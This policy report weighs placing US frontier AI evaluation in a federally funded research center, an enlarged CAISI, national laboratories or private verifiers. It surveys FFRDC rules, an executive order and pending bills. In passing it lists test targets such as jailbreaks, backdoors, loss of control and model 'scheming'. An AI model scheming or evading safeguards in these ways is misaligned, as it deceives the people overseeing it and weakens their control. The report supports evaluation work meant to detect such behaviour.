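# Arguments for and against a federally funded research center for AI evaluation and safety

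## What is a federally funded research center, and who tests frontier AI for governments now?

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a research organization that the US government pays for and an outside operator runs. The operator, which may be a university, a nonprofit or a company, works under a long-term agreement with a federal agency, called the sponsor. Los Alamos National Laboratory, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and parts of the RAND Corporation are FFRDCs. Since 2023, several groups have proposed that an FFRDC do the government's testing of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office of government employees in the Commerce Department, now has the main responsibility for that testing. Its staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do,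 how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Supporters of moving this work to an FFRDC expect easier hiring, more computing power and more distance from industry, while critics expect delay, cost and looser public control.

*Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a Congressional Research Service (CRS) overview (Gallo, 2026), traces the centers to the Second World War, when the government wanted scientists and engineers to work on the atomic bomb and other weapons. Many people believed then, as many do now, that federal employment rules made them hard to recruit and keep. A contractor's staff are not federal employees, so many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to them. In 1967 a White House science council gave the centers their present name and a list of criteria, including that at least 70% of a center's money come from the federal government.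 The rules moved into the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for government contracts, in 1990. FFRDCs performed 5% of federally funded research and development in fiscal 1953 and 17% in fiscal 2024.

### The definition

The FAR currently has two texts on these centers, which differ little in substance. *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* is the codified text, and *FAR Overhaul* is a shorter rewrite of the whole part on research contracting. According to the National Law Review, agencies have put the rewritten FAR into effect through "class deviations", agency-wide departures from the codified text, ahead of formal rulemaking. PolicyRisk's regulation tracker entry, *Revolutionary Trilogy Continues With FAR Simplification*, lists October 19, 2026 as the deadline for comments on the proposed rule for this part.

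In both, an FFRDC meets a special long-term research or development need that existing government staff and contractors cannot meet as effectively. An agency has to show only that others would do the work less well, not that they could not do it at all. Because the need must be long-term, a single study or a one-year surge of testing would not qualify.

The sponsor manages, funds and is responsible for the center. Several agencies can share that role if one of them agrees to lead. The sponsor and the center sign a sponsoring agreement that lasts at most five years. After a review, the sponsor may renew it for up to five years at a time. The agreement must state the center's purpose, say whether the center may take work from anyone besides its sponsor, and set out what happens to any retained earnings. It must also provide for closing the center, including who would then own the capital assets.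 Renewals can continue for decades, and Gallo notes that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964.

An FFRDC has more access than an ordinary contractor to government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary data, and to government employees, equipment and buildings. For AI testing, the supplier would be the model's developer, and the data might include an unreleased model or the results of internal safety tests. However, the access clause covers only what the center may see while working for the government, and does not compel a company to hand over a model.

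In exchange, the center accepts limits. It must act in the public interest with objectivity and independence, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest (other work or interests that could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage), and disclose its affairs to the sponsor. It also may not use its privileged position to compete with private firms. *FAR Overhaul* is firmer on this point than the codified text, using "must not" where the codified text describes such competition as not "the Government's intent". The sponsoring agreement must also bar the center from bidding against non-FFRDCs for federal contracts, except contracts to operate an FFRDC. The operator's parent organization and its other subsidiaries can still bid.

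### One task, from request to report

The Department of Homeland Security offers a well-documented example, because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, examined how the department uses two of its centers. GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2024) reviewed 118 of the 732 task orders that the department issued between September 2014 and February 2023. RAND runs one center, which does operational analysis. MITRE, a nonprofit that works mostly for government, runs the other, which does systems engineering.

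Each center has an umbrella contract, and the department buys individual pieces of work by placing task orders under it. RAND's contract, awarded in 2022 without competition, is worth $495 million over five years.

When an office in the department wants a study, it assigns a contracting officer and a contracting officer's representative to see that the contract's terms are met, and a program manager to oversee the work and deal with the center. The office writes a task order proposal and sends it to the department's FFRDC Program Management Office. Officials there conduct an "appropriateness" review to determine whether the work meets the requirements for an FFRDC, and issue a certificate if it does. The program manager then sends a procurement request package to the procurement office, which issues the order. Either the requesting office or the department's science directorate pays. The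 center does the work and delivers what the order specified, such as a report, dataset or assessment.

After a center delivers its work, the management office surveys the people who requested it. The office uses their answers in a yearly assessment of each center's technical quality, responsiveness, value, cost and timeliness. A fuller review comes in the fourth year of each five-year contract, early enough for the department to find another operator or end its sponsorship before the contract expires.

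GAO found that response rates to the survey ranged from 43% to 100%, and that officials had not analyzed whether the missing answers distorted the results. It also found that five parts of the department have their own research budgets and did not have to tell the science directorate what they were funding, so two teams could end up studying the same thing. The department accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations.

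An AI evaluation could follow the same path. A Commerce official might want to know whether a new model gives real help to someone breaking into a computer network. The official would write that question into a task order, which another office would certify and a procurement officer would issue. The center's staff would run the tests and send a report to the department, which would decide what to do about the findings.

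Some FFRDCs work toward broad goals rather than filling individual orders. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a memo that proposes a new center for Commerce, describes such an arrangement at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. NASA sets strategic goals, and the laboratory plans its long-term work around them. The laboratory may also compete for missions or propose its own. After the National Academies recommended in 2011 that NASA begin work on returning samples from Mars, NASA decided on a new rover and assigned the laboratory to build and run it. The memo also cites an expert panel that thought the best sponsors set the research objectives and leave the methods to the laboratory. A center that tested every major model on release, and researched test methods in between, would probably resemble the Jet Propulsion Laboratory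 more than the Homeland Security arrangement, because its sponsor could not foresee each release a contract cycle ahead.

### Neighboring kinds of research body

| Body | Who employs the staff | How work usually arrives | May it compete for other federal contracts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency laboratory or in-government institute | The agency, under federal pay and hiring rules | The agency assigns it | Not applicable |
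| FFRDC | A university, nonprofit or company | The sponsor places it without competition, within an agreed mission | No, except to operate an FFRDC |
| Energy Department national laboratory | A contractor, at 16 of 17 laboratories | As for any FFRDC, with the Energy Department as sponsor | As for any FFRDC |
| University-affiliated research center | A university | A Defense Department sponsor awards core work without competition | Yes, with more freedom than an FFRDC |
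| Ordinary contractor | A company or nonprofit | Usually by competition | Yes |

University-affiliated research centers resemble FFRDCs most closely. They too have long-term ties to a sponsor, access to sensitive information and a duty to avoid conflicts of interest, but they must belong to a university and include education in their mission. Gallo counts 15, all sponsored by the Defense Department, and no federal statute defines them. Civilian proposals for AI testing have mostly left them out, perhaps simply for these reasons.

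The line between an FFRDC and an ordinary contractor is more contested. Federal law generally requires open competition for contracts but lets agencies skip it to establish or maintain an essential research capability at an FFRDC. The Professional Services Council, a trade association of firms that lose out under this exception, has argued that private companies can now do systems engineering at least as well as the centers. In 2016 the Defense Business Board, a panel of business leaders that advised the Pentagon, partly agreed, saying that for-profit firms could supply most of the technical services once available only from an FFRDC. It still saw sound reasons to use the centers, such as avoiding conflicts of interest and handling companies' confidential information. Those reasons apply with some force to AI testing, because the tester would see rival firms' unreleased products.

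The label "government-owned, contractor-operated" also causes confusion, because it describes who owns and runs a site, whereas "FFRDC" describes a legal relationship with a sponsor. *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*, from the National Science Foundation's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, applies the label to FFRDCs in general. It fits the Energy Department's laboratories well but a unit inside RAND less well, and the FAR's definition of an FFRDC doesn't depend on who owns the buildings. The National Energy Technology Laboratory is the only national laboratory that is not an FFRDC and the only one that the government operates itself, according to Bureauify's *DOE National Laboratories*. So a proposal to put AI testing in a national laboratory is nearly always a proposal to put it in an existing FFRDC sponsored by the Energy Department.

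The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026) included 41 FFRDCs as of February 2026. Together they spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025. The Energy Department sponsors 16, the Defense Department 10, the National Science Foundation five and Homeland Security three, with the remaining seven divided among other sponsors. Gallo classes 26 of the 41 as research laboratories, 10 as centers for studies and analysis and five as centers for systems engineering. By a count of the list, three organizations run 13 of the centers: MITRE runs six, RAND four and the Institute for Defense Analyses three.

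The Commerce Department, the focus of most AI proposals, has little experience as a sponsor. Through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement and standards agency, it sponsors a cybersecurity center that MITRE has run since 2014. The list also shows Commerce as a co-sponsor, since August 2022, of the Treasury's Center for Enterprise Modernization, which MITRE also runs, but the Federation of American Scientists counts only the cybersecurity center.

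The Defense Department has far more experience with FFRDCs but less freedom to create and use them. Gallo reports that every year since 1993, Congress has used the defense appropriations bill to bar the department from establishing new ones. Congress also limits how much the department can use its existing centers, measured in staff years of technical effort (a staff year is one technical employee's work for a year). Unless Congress lifts the ban, a wholly new center for AI would need a civilian sponsor.

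### CAISI and the UK institute

The Biden administration created CAISI inside NIST as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the center manages voluntary agreements under which frontier developers let it assess their models and give them feedback, tests foreign models, and in theory coordinates federal agencies on AI risk. Chris Fall leads the center, and its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Transformer says the center's staff are few and among the strongest technical people in Washington.

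No statute sets out these duties, and no developer has to submit a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes NIST's early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave the agency access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for publishing the results and did not cover every frontier company. Neither the companies nor other parts of government have to act on CAISI's findings.

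CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal pool for upgrading government technology. A bill before the House to write CAISI into law would provide $20 million a year. RAND's contract with Homeland Security averages $99 million a year. That figure is the contract's value rather than actual spending, and it covers studies of many subjects, but it shows roughly how small the current US testing effort is compared with one mid-sized FFRDC contract.

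The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the obvious comparison because it is also part of a government department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. According to Transformer, it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Given CAISI's $15 million, that implies a little under $90 million a year for UK AISI. The two institutes have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing.

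Like CAISI, the UK institute has no direct regulatory powers, but it seems to have more influence in its own country than CAISI has in the US. Its staff work with the National Cyber Security Centre and contribute findings to regulation, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their recent GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that CAISI found.

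That tally is only weak evidence, because developers choose what to credit in their own reports, and CAISI may have given them findings that were never published. From June 2026 CAISI could not publish its own assessments either, because the administration had stopped it. Still, the British case counts against the view that an institute inside government must stay small. It counts equally against the view that legal authority is the main thing CAISI lacks, since the British institute is larger and has no such authority.

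### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that gave security agencies much of the work on one risk, cyberattack. Much of the order concerns the defense of government networks. Section 3, on frontier models, puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the Defense Department's signals intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge, and requires them to consult NIST, among others. CAISI does not appear in the order.

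The agencies had 60 days to do two things. One was to create a classified process for benchmarking models' advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that designation after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company developing a model could ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the company could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The company and the government would choose these partners together. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. The section does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

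CRS says the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer stays out, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem. Because the benchmarks measure cyber capability, the definition would also exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. Tests for biological weapons risk still fit more naturally under CAISI's voluntary agreements.

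The agencies' deadline was August 1, 2026, but it is hard to tell from outside how far they have carried this out, because the tests are classified and the order does not call for a public report. When CRS described the order on July 9, "covered frontier model" had no public definition. The order relied on existing appropriations and did not make clear what resources the benchmarking would get or which organizations would do the technical work. Transformer wrote that summer that the White House was still pursuing voluntary standards for models and that CAISI would reportedly play a "crucial" role.

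The government also has compulsory powers alongside the voluntary framework. By early July the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department acted through export controls, and that CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, with little effect on the decision. A better-funded tester might have had more evidence to offer, but officials might not have given it more weight, and moving the tests to a contractor would not obviously change that.

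### The choices

The government could found a new FFRDC for AI. The Federation of American Scientists proposes one called the National AI Laboratory (NAIL). The Department of Commerce would sponsor it, and its work would cover evaluation, standards, security research and export controls. To found an FFRDC, the government must formally justify it, give public notice and choose an operator.

It could instead place the work with an existing FFRDC. Under *FAR Overhaul*, all work at a center must fit its purpose, mission, general scope or special competency, and a sponsor that wants to change the basic mission must meet the same requirements as for a new center. An agency that is not the sponsor needs the sponsor's permission to use the center, and the work it wants done must not be otherwise available from the private sector. How much that last condition would limit such work depends on whether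 officials think the private firms and nonprofits that now test AI models are an adequate substitute.

A national laboratory is already an FFRDC by law, but it makes sense to treat it as a separate option because the Energy Department would be the sponsor. The department brings classified facilities, supercomputers and its own oversight practices, including a field office of federal employees at each laboratory.

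The remaining option is to keep testing in government and enlarge CAISI, in NIST or elsewhere, to something like the British scale. Federal pay and hiring rules would still apply to its staff. This option overlaps with the others, because the FAR requires an agency to ensure, before it establishes an FFRDC, that the government has the expertise to evaluate the center's work adequately and objectively. The Federation's memo accordingly proposes that an expanded CAISI oversee the new laboratory, so Commerce would have to recruit more AI specialists into the civil service even if a contractor ran the center.

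## Who has proposed moving AI testing into a research center or national laboratory?

Most proposals to put AI testing in a research center call for a body that can hire quickly, obtain computing power and handle secrets, but would let AI companies refuse a test. Proposals to compel testing come mostly from Congress and tend to name a government agency or private verifiers as the tester. The main exception is a 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which would make developers submit their models to the Energy Department, the sponsor of most national laboratories. In mid-October 2026 Congress had not passed any federal AI law, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

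Several of the plans below come from the Federation of American Scientists, which publishes memos by individual authors. The plans therefore do not represent a single institutional position, and they conflict on some points.

### A new center for the Commerce Department

The National AI Laboratory (NAIL) is the most developed plan for a new FFRDC. A Federation of American Scientists memo proposes it in response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which nearly two-fifths of the recommendations involve the Commerce Department. The memo argues that CAISI gives Commerce a base of expertise, but that federal hiring rules and pay caps will keep the department from building the larger staff it needs. A contractor could pay more, and could let researchers work on basic questions and publish the answers, which many are not free to do at AI companies.

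NAIL's staff would develop evaluations that predict how a model performs on real tasks, and would help turn them into standards that Commerce could promote abroad. They would look for security problems in American and foreign models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), backdoors, leaks of sensitive data and access to dangerous biological knowledge. They would also study whether particular models or chips warrant export controls. Some of this work would be slow research, but some would have to happen soon after a new release or an urgent security report. The laboratory would experiment on models that companies had already trained, and perhaps build small ones from scratch, but it would not train frontier models.

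NAIL's export work could make its testing harder. The memo would not require developers to submit models, so NAIL would depend on voluntary agreements, as CAISI does. A developer might hesitate to give an unreleased model to an organization that advises Commerce on export controls, especially after the administration forced Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The memo doesn't address this problem. CAISI is part of Commerce and has much the same problem, so this is hardly a reason to leave the testing there.

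The memo also proposes a cheaper first step, a prototype called the Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge (TACK), with dozens of researchers and support staff and a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars a year. TACK would do part of NAIL's work and show whether a larger center was worth having. The full NAIL would be closer in size to the Software Engineering Institute, the Defense Department's software research center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has roughly 700 staff. Because TACK would also be an FFRDC, Commerce would have to go through the same founding process for either.

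To found a new FFRDC, Commerce would have to show that existing sources cannot meet its needs effectively, and the memo considers the obvious candidates. The Software Engineering Institute has deep expertise in AI, but it works on defense. MITRE's cybersecurity center, which NIST already sponsors, concentrates on security and does not do general model evaluation. Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley have significant AI programs, but these aim to speed up scientific discovery. The memo describes the centers' current work fairly but says less about what they could do if a sponsor asked and paid them. The White House procurement office, which reviews plans for new FFRDCs, could raise this objection.

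The memo leaves the choice of operator to Commerce and NIST, and suggests that many universities and nonprofits would qualify, including nonprofits devoted to AI measurement. Congress would also authorize a separate nonprofit, the NIST Foundation, to raise private money and run fellowships. The government's February 2026 list of FFRDCs contained no such center, and none of the bills described below would create one, judging by their sponsors' descriptions.

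### Existing defense centers

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published by the Federation of American Scientists on October 9, 2026, Mingyan (Iris) Liu worries less about capacity than about the concentration of authority in one agency. Under Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on voluntary cyber testing, the NSA helps write the classified benchmarks, and its director decides which models exceed the threshold. Liu argues that nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. A false alarm would delay the developer and cost the government money, while a miss would allow a dangerous model to be released without the safeguards it needed.

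Liu also thinks the arrangement discourages companies from volunteering, because they cannot see what the classified benchmarks test for or check whether officials treat rival firms alike.

The remedy is to have existing Defense Department FFRDCs run the tests. Liu names four: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute. All four have done AI and cybersecurity work and have secure facilities. The full text of the memo, which the Federation also posted with *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, lays out a process in five steps:

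1. The agencies that the order already names write the classified benchmarks.
2. A developer volunteers a model. The Defense Department issues a task order to a suitable FFRDC, and the developer gives that center access directly, under confidentiality and cybersecurity protections.
3. The center tests the model on isolated, secure computers. It might check whether the model can find and exploit software weaknesses, or whether the safeguards survive repeated jailbreak attempts. Staff keep complete logs and the versions of the code they used.
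4. The center sends its sponsor a classified report. For each standard, the report gives one of three results: the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or is undetermined. It also explains the methods and their limits.
5. The director of the NSA reads the report and decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".

Liu compares the arrangement to FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services. In FedRAMP, accredited assessors examine a provider's security and write a report, and a federal official then decides whether to accept the risk.

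The timing is not entirely clear. Liu describes the centers as taking over the 30-day assessment before release. Under the order, however, the government may have up to 30 days with a model once the model counts as covered, and the pipeline's tests are supposed to determine whether it does. A developer would therefore have to provide access earlier than under the order, or the agencies would have to fit both stages into the same 30 days. The memo also has no rule for an "undetermined" result, which could be common when testers have little time with a new model. The director would presumably decide those cases on other grounds.

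This also may not add much outside scrutiny, because the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which sponsors all four centers. The NSA itself sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses center. Liu argues that the centers are independent mainly because they take no funding from the developers they would assess, and so have no stake in the result. That answers a worry about industry influence, but Liu's main worry was about the NSA checking its own work. Liu concedes that FFRDCs are "not perfectly insulated" and claims only that they would improve on the present arrangement. That seems right, since a written technical record from a separate organization would at least make an inconvenient result harder to ignore.

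NAIL's proposers consider the Software Engineering Institute unsuitable, while Liu considers it suitable, mostly because the testing would serve different customers. NAIL's proposers want general evaluation for Commerce, including work on standards and exports, and the institute does not do that. Liu wants cyber tests for defense agencies, which is close to the institute's existing work. The case for a new center therefore depends heavily on how broad the testing is meant to be. If the government only wanted to test models for dangerous hacking abilities, it could probably use existing centers.

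Liu considered CAISI but rejected it, arguing that it has too few staff to produce evaluations as fast as the order requires and is not one of the national security agencies the order relies on. Liu expects the plan to produce 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first. It needs no new center but would need funding, which Liu estimates very roughly at $30 million to $75 million in the first year. In the memo, Liu also asks NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to covered models.

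### The national laboratories

The Energy Department's laboratories were interested in this work earlier. In May 2023 a group of them published a research agenda on AI for science, energy and security, though it was mainly a plan for using AI in research. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI soon gave the department a part in testing too. It required the department to develop tools and testbeds for checking whether models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and similar threats. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

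Senators proposed versions of the idea in two bills. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico, home to Los Alamos and Sandia national laboratories, introduced the TEST AI Act in October 2023. It would have had NIST and the Energy Department work together on testbeds, which are shared facilities for trying out AI systems and ways of measuring them. In July 2024, Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced the broader Department of Energy AI Act. It would have authorized a large AI research program with new centers at the laboratories and directed the department to evaluate and reduce the safety and security risks of AI. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and neither would have required companies to hand over their models.

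The national laboratories have secret knowledge that some AI tests require. To judge whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons is correct, for example, a tester has to know the correct answer, which is usually secret. The government could get that knowledge without moving its AI institute. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, set up a taskforce on testing for national security risks, and its members included the Energy Department and ten of the laboratories.

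Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a far more demanding scheme than the earlier proposals. Within 90 days of the bill's passage, the Energy Department would have to start an evaluation program, with some of the tests classified. Any developer that used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model would have to take part and, on request, provide code, training data, model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and design details. A developer could not release a model without complying, and would face daily fines for violations. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of the models covered, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

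The tests in the bill would cover weapons, attacks on infrastructure, loss of control over an AI system, "scheming" by a model, and serious damage to civil liberties and competition. The Energy Department would use the results to draw up a plan for permanent federal oversight. Putting the program in that department makes sense for the nuclear questions and perhaps the biological ones, but it is harder to see what a physics laboratory would add to an assessment of competition or civil liberties.

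The senators' reasons are more about making testing mandatory than about which department runs it. Blumenthal said AI companies had rushed to market without basic testing, and he wanted "a federal entity" watching for threats. Hawley said Congress and the public needed better information about the risks. Neither reason is specific to the Energy Department. The bill also places the program in the department without naming a laboratory, although the department would probably use its laboratories, since they have most of its scientists and supercomputers.

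In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, welcomes the bill as a domestic foundation that stronger governance could build on, and as a way for the government to keep track of a fast-changing field. On this view, having an office with the staff and legal access to respond later matters more than the first round of tests.

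The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released in June 2026, would have given the national laboratories a smaller role, supplementing CAISI rather than replacing it. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the draft would have written CAISI into law and authorized $100 million a year for it. It would also have directed the Energy Department, NIST and the National Science Foundation to set up a testbed program in which public and private laboratories could evaluate AI systems together. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) lists the national laboratories among the participants.

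On November 19, 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE ("Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations") AI Act. According to the announcement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would include mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency power to stop a dangerous model. Maloy said it would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check developers' work. The sponsors did not say in the announcement who would do the checking, and they mentioned no national laboratory. Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text.

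### Keeping the tests in an agency

The Federation of American Scientists also published the most detailed alternative that would keep testing inside government. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo by one of its AI safety fellows from about mid-2025, proposes building CAISI into a much larger "CAISI+" within Commerce, with 80 to 150 technical staff and an annual budget of $67 million to $155 million. It would have special hiring authorities and higher pay scales, which the author thinks could ease the government's hiring problem without a contractor.

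CAISI+ would evaluate models and conduct safety research, as NAIL would. Its third function most clearly calls for a government office. The director would become the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council, and could issue warnings, contribute to the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior officials. The author argues that industry consultations and companies' own reports cannot do this job. A contractor could supply the analysis for such a warning, but it would be odd to let one convene senior security officials.

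The plan still uses the national laboratories. CAISI+ would borrow their classified computers while it built its own highly secure facility for the most sensitive models. Afterwards it would rent extra computing from the laboratories for less sensitive tests. Testing would begin under CAISI's existing voluntary agreements, and the White House would study whether the government needed new powers, such as a right of access to models. The goal was full operation by early 2027, but CAISI's funding has stayed flat, so that date now looks unachievable.

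The AI Security and Innovation Act would require a study of moving CAISI and leave the choice of host for later.

A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would have the NSA review certain AI models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that they introduced the bill, the American AI Security Act, on November 10, 2026. The Commerce Department would write the regulations with the Defense Department, the NSA and others. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before releasing it or deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would check whether the model has serious cyber capabilities or could help someone develop chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to finish the review and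 could extend that by another 30.

Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. An agency with too few testers would therefore let models through because it ran out of time.

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. This argument is much stronger against a small nonprofit or a startup than against Lincoln Laboratory or Los Alamos, which have cleared staff and classified facilities. His bill could be combined with the proposal in Liu's memo, so that the law compels developers to submit their models and an FFRDC runs the tests for the NSA.

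### Private verifiers

Trahan and Obernolte would rely on private organizations for much of the checking. Their June draft would require every large frontier developer to hire one or more "independent verification organizations" licensed by CAISI, according to a fact sheet from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). These organizations would continually assess whether the developer's safety framework did enough to reduce catastrophic risks, including cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control. The sponsors argue that private bodies are more agile than a federal regulator and can use the same technology as the AI companies.

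A private verifier judges whether a company's whole system of precautions is adequate, rather than testing each new model, and might rely on tests run by others. So private verification does not rule out a government research center, though the two would compete for the small number of people who can do this work.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) followed in July. Its stated purpose is federal oversight of frontier AI in interstate commerce, and its full name includes "Independent Evaluation." Like the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that on November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised version, which would let states keep stricter AI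 laws, but had not yet released the text. A compliance blog, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, adds that the revision would create an Office of AI Security and, with less certainty, that it would guarantee verifiers embedded access.

Anthropic has pitched its own draft bill to lawmakers. CNA, citing Politico, reports that the bill would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each lab and its models. Labs could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could ask a federal judge to halt the model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

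*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that no independent market for AI assurance exists yet, so the government must do the work first and hand it over gradually as approved private firms appear. The group does not insist on a particular kind of government body, and an FFRDC might suit the transition. But sponsors have renewed some FFRDC contracts for decades, and a center might be reluctant to give up its work.

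Analysts at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, propose a different split, in which Congress would invest heavily in CAISI so that it can supply shared test methods, while other officials handle licensing and enforcement. Test methods are a problem for every proposal here. In a June critique of OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations for severe risks and third-party audits, depend on methods that nobody has yet developed. Whether a bill assigns the testing to the NSA, a laboratory or a private firm, the tester will have to do a good deal of research first. That favors bodies that can do research as well as inspections, and FFRDCs are set up to do research.

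The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators, help fund them and act as a neutral go-between in assigning them to audits. The Federation objects that safety claims now rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they choose.

Government and private companies already do some of this work together. In October 2026 Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, released DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies judge the chemistry risks of models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first from the company's partnership with the Commerce center. The article's name for the center, CAISSI, suggests that it has been renamed again.

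### Status in December 2026

| Proposal | Author and date | Who would test or check | Must developers take part? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEST AI Act | Luján, 2023 | NIST and Energy Department testbeds | No | 2023 bill lapsed in January 2025 |
| Department of Energy AI Act | Manchin and Murkowski, 2024 | Energy Department and its laboratories | No | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| CAISI+ | Federation fellow, about mid-2025 | An enlarged CAISI | No, at first | Memo |
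| NAIL, with TACK as prototype | Federation memo, after July 2025 | A new FFRDC for Commerce | No | Memo |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | Energy Department | Yes | Not law |
| Great American AI Act | Trahan and Obernolte, June 2026 | CAISI, private verifiers and a shared testbed | Yes, for verification | Draft that led to the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte and Trahan, July 2026 | Private verifiers | Yes, for verification | Introduced; Trahan is revising it |
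| Classified benchmark tests | Liu, October 2026 | Existing defense FFRDCs | No | Memo |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Anthropic, October 2026 | Private evaluators registered with Commerce | Yes | No sponsor announced when reported |
| American AI Security Act | Gottheimer and Lawler, November 2026 | NSA | Yes | In two House committees |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer, November 2026 | Outside reviewers, not yet named | Yes, for safety frameworks and reporting | Outline |

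Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, so Trahan, Jacobs, Beyer, Gottheimer and Blumenthal will all be in the majority. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own testing and auditing bill.

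Committee politics may affect the choice of host. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming House chairs are lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. The Energy Department, the Commerce Department and the NSA answer to different committees, so the choice of tester in a bill also helps determine which committees write the bill and oversee the testing.

The plans for FFRDCs depend less on this calendar. Commerce could start setting up NAIL under existing contracting rules, and the Defense Department could issue the task orders in Liu's plan under agreements it already has, if the work fits each center's mission. Both plans would still need funding from Congress, and neither could require a developer to submit a model.

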